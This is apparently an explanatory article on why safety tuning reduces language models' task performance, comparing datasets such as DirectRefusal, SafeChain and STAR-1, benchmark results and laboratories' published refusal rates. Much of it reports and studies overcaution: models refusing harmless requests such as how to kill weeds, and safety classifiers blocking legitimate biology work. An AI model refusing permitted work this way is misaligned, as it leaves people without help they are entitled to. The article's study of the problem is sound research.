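# Why Safety-Tuned Language Models Lose Task Performance, and Whether Their Training Data Is to Blame

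## What safety tuning does and what its training examples look like

Safety tuning trains a language model to decline harmful requests or handle them safely. Developers usually apply it after the model has learned general language and knowledge. It generally makes models safer, but many then solve fewer mathematics problems, refuse harmless questions or give less substantial answers. A common explanation is that the training examples are at fault, perhaps because they cover too few situations or consist of text the model would never have written itself. Researchers have tested this explanation mostly on open models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone can download those of an open model. Results from models of this size may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

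### From pretraining to safety tuning

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights until it predicts a very large body of text well. The result, called a base model, continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions, let alone refuse them.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It normally begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example responses token by token. Each example pairs a request *x* with a response *y* of *T* tokens, and training lowers the negative log-likelihood of that response:

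$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

θ stands for the weights and *y*<sub>&lt;t</sub> for the part of the response before token *t*. A token to which the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while a token at 0.001 adds about 6.9. Training therefore changes the weights much more to fit unfamiliar wording than familiar wording, whether or not the wording has anything to do with safety. The formula also has no term for algebra, programming or anything else absent from the examples, so a change of weights that makes refusals more likely and algebra worse still lowers the loss.

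Supervised fine-tuning gives the model only responses to copy, whereas preference training also uses responses that were judged worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes it, people rank alternative answers and a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Developers typically run it after supervised fine-tuning, according to *WildTrace* (2026).

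The methods also differ in where their training text comes from. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on a fixed set of responses, often written by people or other models, which researchers call off-policy training. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses during training and receives a score for each, which makes the training on-policy.

Much of the recent evidence concerns reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before the answer. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, see no obvious difference in structure between these and ordinary chat models. Developers make reasoning models by training a chat model further, either on long worked solutions or with rewards for answers that a simple program can check.

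Most developers apply safety tuning after pretraining, through supervised fine-tuning and preference training, according to *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), which proposes an earlier stage. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared models at successive training stages and found that base models refuse almost nothing, while the same models after instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on requests and answers) reliably refuse harmful requests but also refuse more harmless ones.

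Reasoning models often need a second round of safety tuning, because reasoning training weakens the refusal behaviour that a chat model has already learned. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that a chat model with 32 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 16.7% of their test questions before reasoning training and to 60.4% afterwards. Their experiments therefore apply reasoning training first and then safety tuning, an order modelled on the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it built its reasoning model R1.

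### Three public sets of safety examples

Huang and colleagues made the simplest set, DirectRefusal, from an existing collection of harmful questions and refusals. They added the same short thought to every pair, "I should not answer this question!", so each example is formatted like a reasoning model's output but contains almost no reasoning. The set contains no harmless requests. They trained on 1,000 of these examples for five passes.

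Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a larger and more mixed set in *SafeChain*. They drew 50,000 requests from WildJailbreak, which combines harmful and benign requests with plain and adversarial wording (wording that imitates attempts to trick a model), taking 12,500 from each of the four combinations. R1-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, wrote five responses to each request. The team kept a request only if Llama-Guard, an automatic safety classifier, passed all five, then picked one response at random. That left 40,000 examples, 22,112 benign and 17,888 harmful. The filter removed more harmful requests than benign ones, so the set has fewer examples of the kind R1-70B answered less reliably. Huang and colleagues tested SafeChain using only 1,000 of its plainly harmful requests, so their results concern a much narrower set than the one Jiang and colleagues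 trained on.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) prioritized quality over quantity in *STAR-1*. They gathered 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and cut them to 40,961 by removing near-duplicates. They also wrote a safety policy for each of eight categories of harm, such as privacy or self-harm, stating how the model should respond in different cases. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted the requests into the categories, and DeepSeek-R1 used the matching policy to write out its reasoning and an answer to each request. GPT-4o then graded the results from 0 to 10 on three points: whether they were safe, whether they applied the relevant rules and no others, and whether the reasoning was coherent. Only 2,368 examples scored 10 on all three. The team reduced these to 1,000, all with harmful requests, by repeatedly discarding examples whose source and category were both over-represented.

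The invented examples below show how the formats differ. Three of them start from the same mildly improper request.

| Set | Request | Thought | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | How can I read my sister's diary without her noticing? | I should not answer this question! | I can't help with reading another person's private diary. |
| SafeChain, harmful | How can I read my sister's diary without her noticing? | Okay, so the user wants to look at a diary that belongs to a sister. Maybe it's curiosity, or maybe worry about her. Either way the diary is private. I could suggest talking to her. | I can't help with that. If you are worried about your sister, you could ask her how she is doing. |
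| SafeChain, benign | I lost the key to my own diary. How do I open it? | Okay, it's the user's own diary, so there is no problem here. Locks like that are usually simple. Let me think about what would avoid damage. | Try the key from a similar diary first. If that fails, a locksmith can open the clasp without tearing the cover. |
| STAR-1 | How can I read my sister's diary without her noticing? | This falls under the privacy policy. Rule 1 requires a refusal when someone seeks private information without consent. The sister has not consented, so the rule applies. | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. |

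### What "lower performance" can mean

In studies of safety tuning, a loss of "performance" can mean at least three things. The first is lower accuracy on tasks unrelated to safety, which Huang and colleagues call the safety tax in their work on reasoning models. They measured it on competition mathematics and doctoral-level science questions, which no reasonable policy would require a model to refuse. The second is over-refusal, in which the model declines a harmless request, such as how to kill the weeds in a lawn, usually because it resembles a harmful one. The third is that the model still answers but less usefully than before, leaving out practical steps or covering less of the topic.

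That last loss is easy to miss because mathematics scores and refusal counts don't measure it. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, looked for it by comparing safety-tuned models with copies whose refusal mechanism had been disabled. They asked another model to judge which answer was more helpful. Refusals accounted for only part of the difference. When both models complied, the judge's reasons were most often about how usable and complete the answer was.

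The distinction between over-refusal and lost ability also matters for diagnosis. Yoon and colleagues point out that ordinary benchmark questions rarely trigger a model's safety mechanisms, so a drop in benchmark scores suggests a wider side effect, such as forgetting. A model might keep its full score in mathematics and still refuse to discuss weedkiller. A fix for over-refusal might then do nothing for a model that has lost mathematical ability.

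An older term, alignment tax, covers any capability lost through training on human preferences or values. It appeared in the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2019 talk *AI alignment landscape*, where a commenter defined it as the "extra technical cost for safety", though people often trace it to a 2021 paper from the AI company Anthropic, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. In that paper, Askell, Bai and colleagues set out to measure whether aligned models perform worse than unaligned ones. They put fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant before the model's input, without any safety tuning, and found that small models then wrote worse computer code while their two largest wrote better code. They cautioned that stronger interventions might still reduce performance.

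OpenAI's researchers adopted the term "alignment tax" in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), where they worried that developers might not use a method with a high tax. Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* defines a performance tax as a drop in a model's score on some capability, from *Z* before alignment to *Z′* afterwards. Leike prefers to express this tax as the extra computation the aligned model needs to get back to *Z*. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. The essay treats the money and time that alignment takes as separate taxes, which are not discussed below.

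### The data explanation and its rivals

The claim that the examples are to blame comes in two versions, and they call for different remedies.

The narrow-data version is that the examples cover too few kinds of request or response. If every example pairs a harmful request with a refusal, as in DirectRefusal, a model that refuses everything can achieve the same training loss as one that refuses only harmful requests. This version predicts that adding harmless requests with helpful answers will reduce the damage, especially the over-refusal, even if another model writes those answers. Wang and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they added to STAR-1 up to 915 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1 answered these too, so the additions widened the coverage without changing which model wrote the responses. The wording of the responses can also be too narrow. *Refuse without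 Refusal* (2026) replaced a single stock refusal with fifteen phrasings, and the models then answered more of the harmless questions that looked harmful. They still answered fewer than models whose training responses gave an explanation with no refusal sentence.

According to the distribution-mismatch version, performance drops because the example responses differ from what the model itself would write. A student model that must copy another model's phrasing, length and habits of reasoning is trained on many tokens to which it assigns low probability, and the loss function makes those tokens change the weights most. If this is right, the model should lose less performance when it writes its own responses to the same requests, and more when the examples are less probable under the model. Adding harmless requests would help little if the answers still came from another model.

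Huang and colleagues made a similar guess. Of their three reasoning models, DeepSeek's lost the least accuracy after training on SafeChain, whose responses came from a closely related model. But its harmful answers also fell by much less than those of s1.1-32B, their main test model, so the training may have changed it less. The third model, LIMO32B, lost accuracy without becoming any safer, which doesn't fit either explanation well.

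Comparing whole datasets can rarely distinguish between the two versions. The full SafeChain set differs from DirectRefusal in its range of requests, its harmless half and its long reasoning, which is closer to what a reasoning model already writes. Any of these could be the cause if SafeChain does less damage. Jiang and colleagues came closer to a clean test by building a second set that pairs SafeChain's requests with responses from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI chat model. This keeps the requests the same but replaces long chains of thought with direct answers, so both the author and the format of the responses change.

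Safety tuning may also reduce task performance for reasons other than its examples. The training procedure may matter more, because copying fixed responses (off-policy learning) could displace abilities that practice on the model's own attempts (on-policy learning) would preserve. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) organises its survey of the field around this distinction. The damage may depend on how far the weights move, in which case methods such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains only a small addition to the weights, should reduce it with the same examples. The order of training may determine which training effects last. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that models trained for helpfulness first and safety second ended up much like models trained for safety alone. Some of the loss may also be intended or unavoidable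 because, as Askell and colleagues noted, helpfulness to a user conflicts with harmlessness to others whenever the user wants help with something harmful.

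## How much performance is lost, and in which models

Published results range from a small gain to the loss of half a model's accuracy. The largest losses are in open reasoning models trained only on refusals. Laboratories publish over-refusal rates for the commercial models that most people use, but very little about how safety tuning affects those models' other abilities.

### Early measurements on chat models

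OpenAI published the first well-known measurements in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how the company turned GPT-3, a base model, into an assistant called InstructGPT, in versions of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Contractors wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts and ranked model answers to another 33,000. The team then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts from customers. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but it scored lower than GPT-3 on several public tests. These covered answering questions about a passage (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text (HellaSwag), and translating French to English.

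The team recovered part of the loss by mixing pretraining text back into the reinforcement learning. The full objective, which training maximises, was

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(z)\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score for an answer *y* to the request *x*, and π and π₀ are the probabilities that the model assigns now and assigned before reinforcement learning began. The logarithm in the first bracket, averaged over the model's answers, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's current probability distribution is from its original one. A larger β therefore keeps the model closer to its starting point. The last term, weighted by γ, raises the probability of ordinary pretraining text *z*.

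Adding the pretraining term reduced the losses on every test and lifted HellaSwag above GPT-3's score, although DROP, SQuAD and translation stayed below. The contractors liked the answers about as much as before. Raising β instead, to keep the model closer to its starting point, cut the reward sharply and never fully restored DROP and SQuAD. Training on pretraining text thus preserved earlier abilities better than raising β did, an early hint that what the fine-tuning data leaves out can matter.

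The InstructGPT losses were an alignment tax in the wide sense, but they are weak evidence about safety tuning. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) points out that OpenAI's method included no harmlessness training. The tests were also a poor match for customers' requests, of which about 18% were for classification and question answering, compared with 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming. Similar losses have occurred beyond GPT-3. In a later study by Lin and colleagues, described in the 2025 survey by Wang and colleagues, human-feedback training again reduced performance on translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy in that study was averaging the weights from before and after training.

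Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained models for harmlessness. Crowdworkers talked to a model and chose between two responses at each step. Some asked for help and picked the better response. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, which the researchers treated as the worse one in training. They then compared the trained models with the untuned ones on seven tests of knowledge, language and common sense.

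The smaller models lost performance, which the team called "severe 'alignment taxes'". The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters outperformed the raw models on every test except TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, when the prompt contained only the question. When it also included a few solved examples, they scored the same as the raw models. Human feedback probably helped the larger models recognise what a question was asking for, as solved examples do equally well, but didn't add to their knowledge. Models already trained on code also wrote better code after the feedback training.

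As a partial explanation, Bai and colleagues cited earlier findings that larger models are less prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities while learning new ones. They warned that extrapolating to large models from research on small ones alone could be misleading.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported a similar result for a much stronger model. On the multiple-choice parts of a large set of human exams, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before human-feedback training and 74.0% after it, though the training made the model's confidence a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. The training included rewards for refusing harmful requests and for answering innocuous ones, but the comparison covers all of the human-feedback training at once, so a gain from the rest could have offset a loss from the safety part.

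### Large losses in reasoning models

By 2023, the alignment tax seemed to be either limited to small models or largely avoidable with careful training. But in *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues found that ten minutes of safety tuning could erase everything a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model had gained from its reasoning training.

Researchers disagree about whether the safety tax can be zero. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a training method for reasoning models, counts a tax only if reasoning performance falls, so the tax can be zero. The survey by Wang and colleagues instead describes the tax as a sacrifice that safety training "will inevitably" bring. This definition assumes that performance is lost, which should be tested experimentally.

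Other researchers had made the main test model, s1.1-32B, by supervised fine-tuning of the chat model Qwen-32B-instruct on worked solutions. Huang and colleagues trained one copy of s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal and another on their 1,000 SafeChain examples, using full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. Training took about 10 minutes on DirectRefusal and about 15 on SafeChain, using eight Nvidia H200 chips.

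They measured accuracy on AIME24 (a school mathematics competition), GPQA (a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science) and MATH500 (a set of competition mathematics problems). To measure safety, they asked each model 1,000 harmful questions and used an automatic classifier to judge the answers. The numbers of correct answers below are calculated from the published percentages and the size of each test.

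| Model | AIME24 (30 questions) | GPQA (198) | MATH500 (500) | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct, before reasoning training | 5 (16.67%) | 80 (40.40%) | 326 (65.20%) | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, before safety tuning | 12 (40.00%) | 116 (58.59%) | 458 (91.60%) | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 4 (13.33%) | 70 (35.35%) | 244 (48.80%) | 32.49% | 0.8% |
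| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 9 (30.00%) | 102 (51.52%) | 437 (87.40%) | 56.31% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it cut average accuracy by 30.91 points and left the model worse on all three tests than the chat model it came from. SafeChain roughly halved harmful answers and lowered average accuracy by 7.09 points. For each point of reduction in harmful answers, accuracy fell by about 0.24 points with SafeChain and 0.52 with DirectRefusal. This comparison slightly favors DirectRefusal, because it and the safety test draw on the same collection of questions, BeaverTails, while SafeChain's requests come from elsewhere.

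The team repeated the experiment on two more reasoning models, measuring accuracy only on GPQA. With DirectRefusal, DeepSeek's model lost 15.16 points and its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 6.3%, while LIMO32B lost 14.64 points and its rate fell from 29.5% to 1.2%. With SafeChain, DeepSeek's model lost 1.01 points and its harmful answers fell to 42.1%, while LIMO32B lost 8.08 points and its harmful answers rose to 30.5%. All three models are based on Qwen-32B-instruct, so the replications vary the reasoning training but not the model family or size.

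Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between reasoning and safety seems unavoidable when a model is trained for one and then the other, which is a strong conclusion to draw from two datasets and one training method. They acknowledged that reinforcement learning might behave differently, and quoted DeepSeek's account of R1. R1's final training stage aimed to improve harmlessness and reasoning together, whereas the safety stage in their own experiment included no reasoning problems.

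Huang and colleagues' results also conflict with those of Jiang and colleagues, who reported that training on SafeChain preserved reasoning and even raised scores on some benchmarks. But Jiang and colleagues used the full dataset, including its benign requests, on two smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The closest match in Huang and colleagues' work, the DeepSeek model trained on SafeChain, lost 1.01 points, or two questions out of 198. The conflict is therefore much smaller for models of that kind than for s1.1-32B.

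The contrast with the 2022 results is harder to explain by size, since a 32-billion-parameter model lost heavily where a 13-billion-parameter one had gained. The training methods differed. Bai and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, with data that mixed requests for help with attempts to cause harm, while Huang and colleagues trained their model to copy fixed responses to harmful requests only. The tests differed too. A multiple-choice question about common sense needs no long calculation, but a competition problem may take thousands of tokens of reasoning, with many more chances for error.

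The length of the reasoning in the safety examples can't be the whole explanation either. DirectRefusal has much shorter reasoning than SafeChain and did more damage, but *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a later study by Zhang and colleagues in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and accuracy.

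### How to read the scores

AIME24 has 30 questions, so each one is worth 3.33 points. DirectRefusal's fall from 40.00% to 13.33% is a drop from 12 correct answers to 4, and SafeChain's fall to 30.00% is a loss of three correct answers. The published average weights the three tests equally, so one AIME24 question counts almost 17 times as much as one MATH500 question. If all 728 questions count equally, accuracy falls from 80.5% to 43.7% with DirectRefusal and to 75.3% with SafeChain. DirectRefusal's loss of 36.8 points is larger than its loss in the published average, while SafeChain's loss of 5.2 points is smaller.

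Chance matters as well. When a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error, a measure of how much the score would typically vary with a different sample of questions, is approximately

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For s1.1-32B before safety tuning this comes to about 9 points on AIME24, 3.5 on GPQA and 1.2 on MATH500. DirectRefusal's loss of 43 points on MATH500 is far too large to be chance. SafeChain's losses are less certain. They come to about 0.8 standard errors of the difference on AIME24, 1.4 on GPQA and 2.2 on MATH500, and researchers usually want about 2 before they rule out chance. Since all three scores fell, some real loss is likely, but its size is uncertain. (This treats the scores as independent. Both models answered the same questions, so comparing their answers one by one would give a more precise estimate.)

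Huang and colleagues give no error estimates, which is normal in this field. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Even a statistically significant drop in score may not mean that the model has lost an ability. Evaluators limit how many tokens a model may write, and a model that starts to reason at greater length can hit the limit before it states an answer. The scoring program may also expect answers in a particular format, so a correct answer can score zero if safety examples have taught the model a different one. A model that has learned to refuse too readily may decline to solve an equation, which the benchmark records as a wrong answer.

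DirectRefusal could have had a similar effect by shortening the model's reasoning. Over five passes through the data, the model was trained on the same one-sentence thought 5,000 times. If it then also thought for only a sentence about mathematics, it would perform much like a model without reasoning training. Some of the scores fit this explanation. On GPQA, the DeepSeek model fell to 40.40%, exactly the score of Qwen-32B-instruct, and s1.1-32B got 4 questions right on AIME24 where Qwen-32B-instruct got 5. The MATH500 score fits less well because it is far below Qwen-32B-instruct's. Huang and colleagues reported accuracy but not the length of the models' reasoning or how many wrong answers were refusals, so their results can't show how much of the lost performance a different prompt could recover.

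The training settings may also have contributed to the loss. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and a rate that is too high will damage a model whatever the examples contain. Huang and colleagues used only one rate, 0.00005. They also didn't train a control model for just as long on 1,000 short, harmless examples, which would have shown how much of the loss came from learning to refuse and how much from five passes over any small set of short texts.

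The safety score also has problems. One of the questions that Huang and colleagues treated as harmful asked for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. The original s1.1-32B worked out a correct answer. After SafeChain training, the model wrongly concluded that no Spanish equivalent began with the same letter, but it listed other Spanish swear words along the way, and the classifier still marked the answer as offensive. Many people would not call the question harmful. A refusal would count as a gain in safety on this test, but another evaluator might count it as over-refusal.

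For the strongest models, the more likely error is to miss a performance loss. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which no longer separated the best models well. If a model could solve almost every problem on a test with ability to spare, safety tuning might reduce that ability without changing the score.

### What laboratories publish about deployed models

Anthropic regularly publishes over-refusal rates. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released with the model in July, reports how five Anthropic models handled harmful requests and harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic tested the models through its developer API and on claude.ai, its consumer service.

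| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests, API | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | 0.03% | not available |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 0.35% | 0.55% |

Even the highest of these rates is about one refusal in 65 harmless requests, and Opus 5 on the API refused about one in 1,100. The rates were already low in 2025, when Anthropic reported 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Opus 4 in the Opus 4.1 card, with margins of error larger than the rates. The company updates its tests between releases, so figures from different cards don't form a reliable trend.

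The models in the table that refused more harmless requests were not consistently safer. Sonnet 5 refused harmless requests most often but was not the safest model, while Fable 5 refused almost none and responded safely to harmful requests nearly as often as Opus 4.8. Safety tuning evidently need not cause frequent over-refusal, at least on the requests Anthropic chose.

Part of the over-refusal on claude.ai comes from the system prompt Anthropic adds there, a set of standing instructions that includes safety guidance, rather than from the model's weights. Opus 5 gave safe responses to 98.54% of harmful requests on claude.ai, up from 96.34% on the API, but it also refused about five times as many harmless requests as it did on the API. The system prompt may not account for the whole difference, because the claude.ai tests always used thinking mode, whereas the API figures combine results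 with and without it.

Anthropic wrote the policy and ran the tests, so the figures cannot measure how often users would find the policy itself too strict. They also exclude the separate classifiers that monitor conversations in the finished product and can block requests. Users may therefore see more refusals than the table shows.

Claude Fable 5 itself refused only 0.01% of harmless test requests on the API, but its biology classifiers blocked so much legitimate work that Anthropic later cut the number of blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The company kept its restrictions on work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could also be used to cause harm.

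The next release allows an unusually clean comparison because its two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable is open to everyone and has stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is available only to vetted users. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable's classifiers will still block some harmless uses because the company chose a wide safety margin. It kept this arrangement for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026.

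*The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. The two models have the same weights, so their training, including any safety examples, cannot explain the gap. The blog attributes it to cybersecurity safeguards that interfered with unrelated tasks. Without such a comparison, a user could easily mistake the gap for damage from safety tuning. The blog also reports that users thought Fable 5 was less intelligent after a relaunch in July, when in fact a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to a weaker model, Opus 4.8.

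To measure the safety tax, a laboratory would have to test the same model with and without safety tuning. Anthropic could do this, because it keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack safeguards, and gives some outside testers versions with and without harmlessness training. But unless otherwise noted, the scores in its system cards come from the final version. When Anthropic does compare versions, it tends to test dangerous skills, such as cybersecurity, where the safeguards are meant to lower performance. It reported that without safeguards, Opus 4.8 was somewhat better than its predecessor on most cybersecurity tests, and that with them it was about equal.

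DeepSeek published one direct figure for this loss in its 2025 report on R1. The model answered 63.7% of questions correctly on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and the company wrote that the score would have been above 70% without the safety stage of reinforcement learning. It attributed the difference to refusals. R1 could apparently still answer the questions it refused, so this loss is closer to over-refusal than to the damage that Huang and colleagues measured.

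The claim that safety tuning "often" lowers performance is well supported for open models that copy a narrow set of refusals. It is unproven for the leading commercial models, because no laboratory appears to have published mathematics or programming scores for two versions of a 2026 flagship model that differ only in safety tuning. High scores on these tests don't rule out a loss, since a model can lead every ranking and still score lower than it would have without safety tuning. For over-refusal, Anthropic's own tests contradict the claim, at least for its models without the added classifiers.

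## Refusing harmless requests: the effect of narrow safety examples

A few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse, but to learn which requests to refuse, it also needs examples of similar requests that it should answer. Otherwise it can learn to react to words that are common in harmful requests, such as "kill", and refuse harmless questions like how to kill weeds. Narrow data explains over-refusal better than it explains any other effect of safety tuning, although some over-refusal has other causes.

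### How a single word can trigger a refusal

Suppose a developer has 100 training requests that contain the word "kill", and all of them ask for help hurting someone and end in a refusal. At least three rules fit all of these examples: refuse everything, refuse any request that contains "kill", or refuse requests that would hurt someone. The developer wants the model to learn the last rule. The invented counts below show how many training examples each rule fits as the developer adds more data.

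| Training examples | Refuse everything | Refuse if "kill" appears | Refuse if a person would be hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests with "kill" | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| The same, plus 900 ordinary requests without "kill" | 100 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| The same, plus 25 harmless requests with "kill" | 100 of 1,025 | 1,000 of 1,025 | 1,025 of 1,025 |

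The 900 ordinary requests rule out refusing everything, but the word "kill" still predicts every refusal. Only the last 25 requests, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, separate the word from the intent. If a model relies on the word alone, the best it can do is to give a refusal a probability of 100/125, or 0.8, whenever "kill" appears. Counting only the choice between refusing and answering, its average loss on those 125 requests is

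$$-(0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2)\approx 0.50$$

A model that judges whether someone would get hurt can bring this loss close to zero. Without the 25 harmless requests, both models could reach zero, so training would not favour either.

In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that several chat models did not follow the intended rule, even though pretraining had already taught them that weeds are not people. They called the problem "lexical overfitting", meaning that a model reacts too strongly to certain words or phrases. They suspected that words like "killing" had appeared mostly in unsafe contexts in the safety data for Meta's Llama 2 chat model, but they could not check because Meta had not published the data.

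The spread of refusals from one request to another also follows from how training works. A small training step on a request *x* changes the model's outputs *z* on another request *x′* by approximately

$$\Delta z(x')\approx-\eta\,K(x',x)\,\nabla_z\mathcal{L}(x),\qquad K(x',x)=J(x')\,J(x)^{\top}$$

Here η is the learning rate and *J* describes how the outputs for a request change with each weight. *K* is large when the outputs for the two requests depend on the same weights in similar ways, so a step that makes the model refuse one request tends to make it refuse the other. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) measured the size of *K* during safety tuning and found it particularly high between harmful requests and harmless ones that looked harmful. Even ordinary requests were more likely to be refused for a time, with the probability reaching about 10% in the early and middle stages of fine-tuning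 a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

Words that aren't violent can also trigger a refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) used GPT-4o to remove the explicitly harmful words from harmful training requests and keep the rest. A request for a step-by-step guide to burglary might become a request for a step-by-step guide. In the models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes while processing text), harmless requests that the models refused were closer to these leftover phrases than harmless requests that they answered. This is only a correlation, but it fits the counting argument that any feature present in the harmful examples and missing from the harmless ones can predict a refusal.

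The responses can also strengthen the link. *Refuse without Refusal* split safety responses into a refusal and an explanation, and found that formulaic openings made models more sensitive to surface cues even when they did not state a refusal.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

XSTest contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, 25 for each of ten kinds of resemblance. Some use a word with two meanings, such as "coke", while others ask about violence in video games, historical atrocities or the private details of fictional characters. The test also has 200 harmful questions, without which a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. Most of these were made by slightly changing a harmless question, for example from how to kill a Python process to how to kill a person.

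Röttger and colleagues sorted all the responses by hand into full answers, full refusals and partial refusals. A partial refusal might warn that killing time at an airport is unsafe and then suggest ways to pass the time. They tested some models with and without a system prompt that emphasised safety.

| Model | Harmless questions fully refused | Harmless questions partly refused | Harmful questions fully refused |
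|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, safety prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 97.5% |

The measured refusal rate depends heavily on the scoring method. The team scored Llama 2's responses to harmless questions with the safety prompt by hand and counted 59.6% as full or partial refusals. A program that searched for phrases such as "I cannot" counted 48.4%, and GPT-4 counted 36.0%. The phrase search also mislabeled some helpful answers as refusals, including GPT-4's advice on disposing of a dead hamster, because the answer began by saying sorry about the hamster. Scores from papers that use different scoring methods are therefore hard to compare.

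XSTest soon became too easy for the better models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of XSTest's harmless questions properly, and introduces a much larger test that was built automatically. Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories and turned each one into five requests meant to look harmful but be harmless. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten request was safe. Removing duplicates and unsafe requests left 80,000 prompts. In a check against experts, the voting models wrongly passed 16% of the harmful requests. If one rewritten request in ten was harmful before the vote, about 1.8% of those that passed would still be harmful, so a model that refused a few of the final prompts might be right to do so.

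The team also selected about 1,000 hard but harmless prompts, each refused by at least three of the largest or newest models, and added 600 harmful ones. Across 32 models, refusals of the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts thus usually refused more of the harmless ones too. This doesn't show that their training data was narrow, because a developer could also produce the pattern by making a model more cautious about everything.

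Over-refusal rates depend heavily on which harmless requests a test contains. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the same models on several tests. The models refused an average of 6.2% of requests from OR-Bench, 12.1% from XSTest and 40.5% from the team's new collection. That collection contains only requests that at least one model refused while the team was building it, so it finds weaknesses efficiently but is a poor measure of how often users meet them. Many of its requests are also ambiguous. Human annotators chose questions that a model could answer safely given enough context, so a refusal is less clearly wrong than for a question about weeds.

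### Early evidence from 2023

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to a fixed set of 20,000 general instructions and answers from Alpaca, a public dataset. To make the safety examples, they took harmful requests from an Anthropic collection of people's attempts to provoke bad answers. GPT-3.5-turbo rephrased these requests as instructions and wrote the responses, most of which were refusals. The team used LoRA to train two of Meta's LLaMA models and one Falcon model, with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

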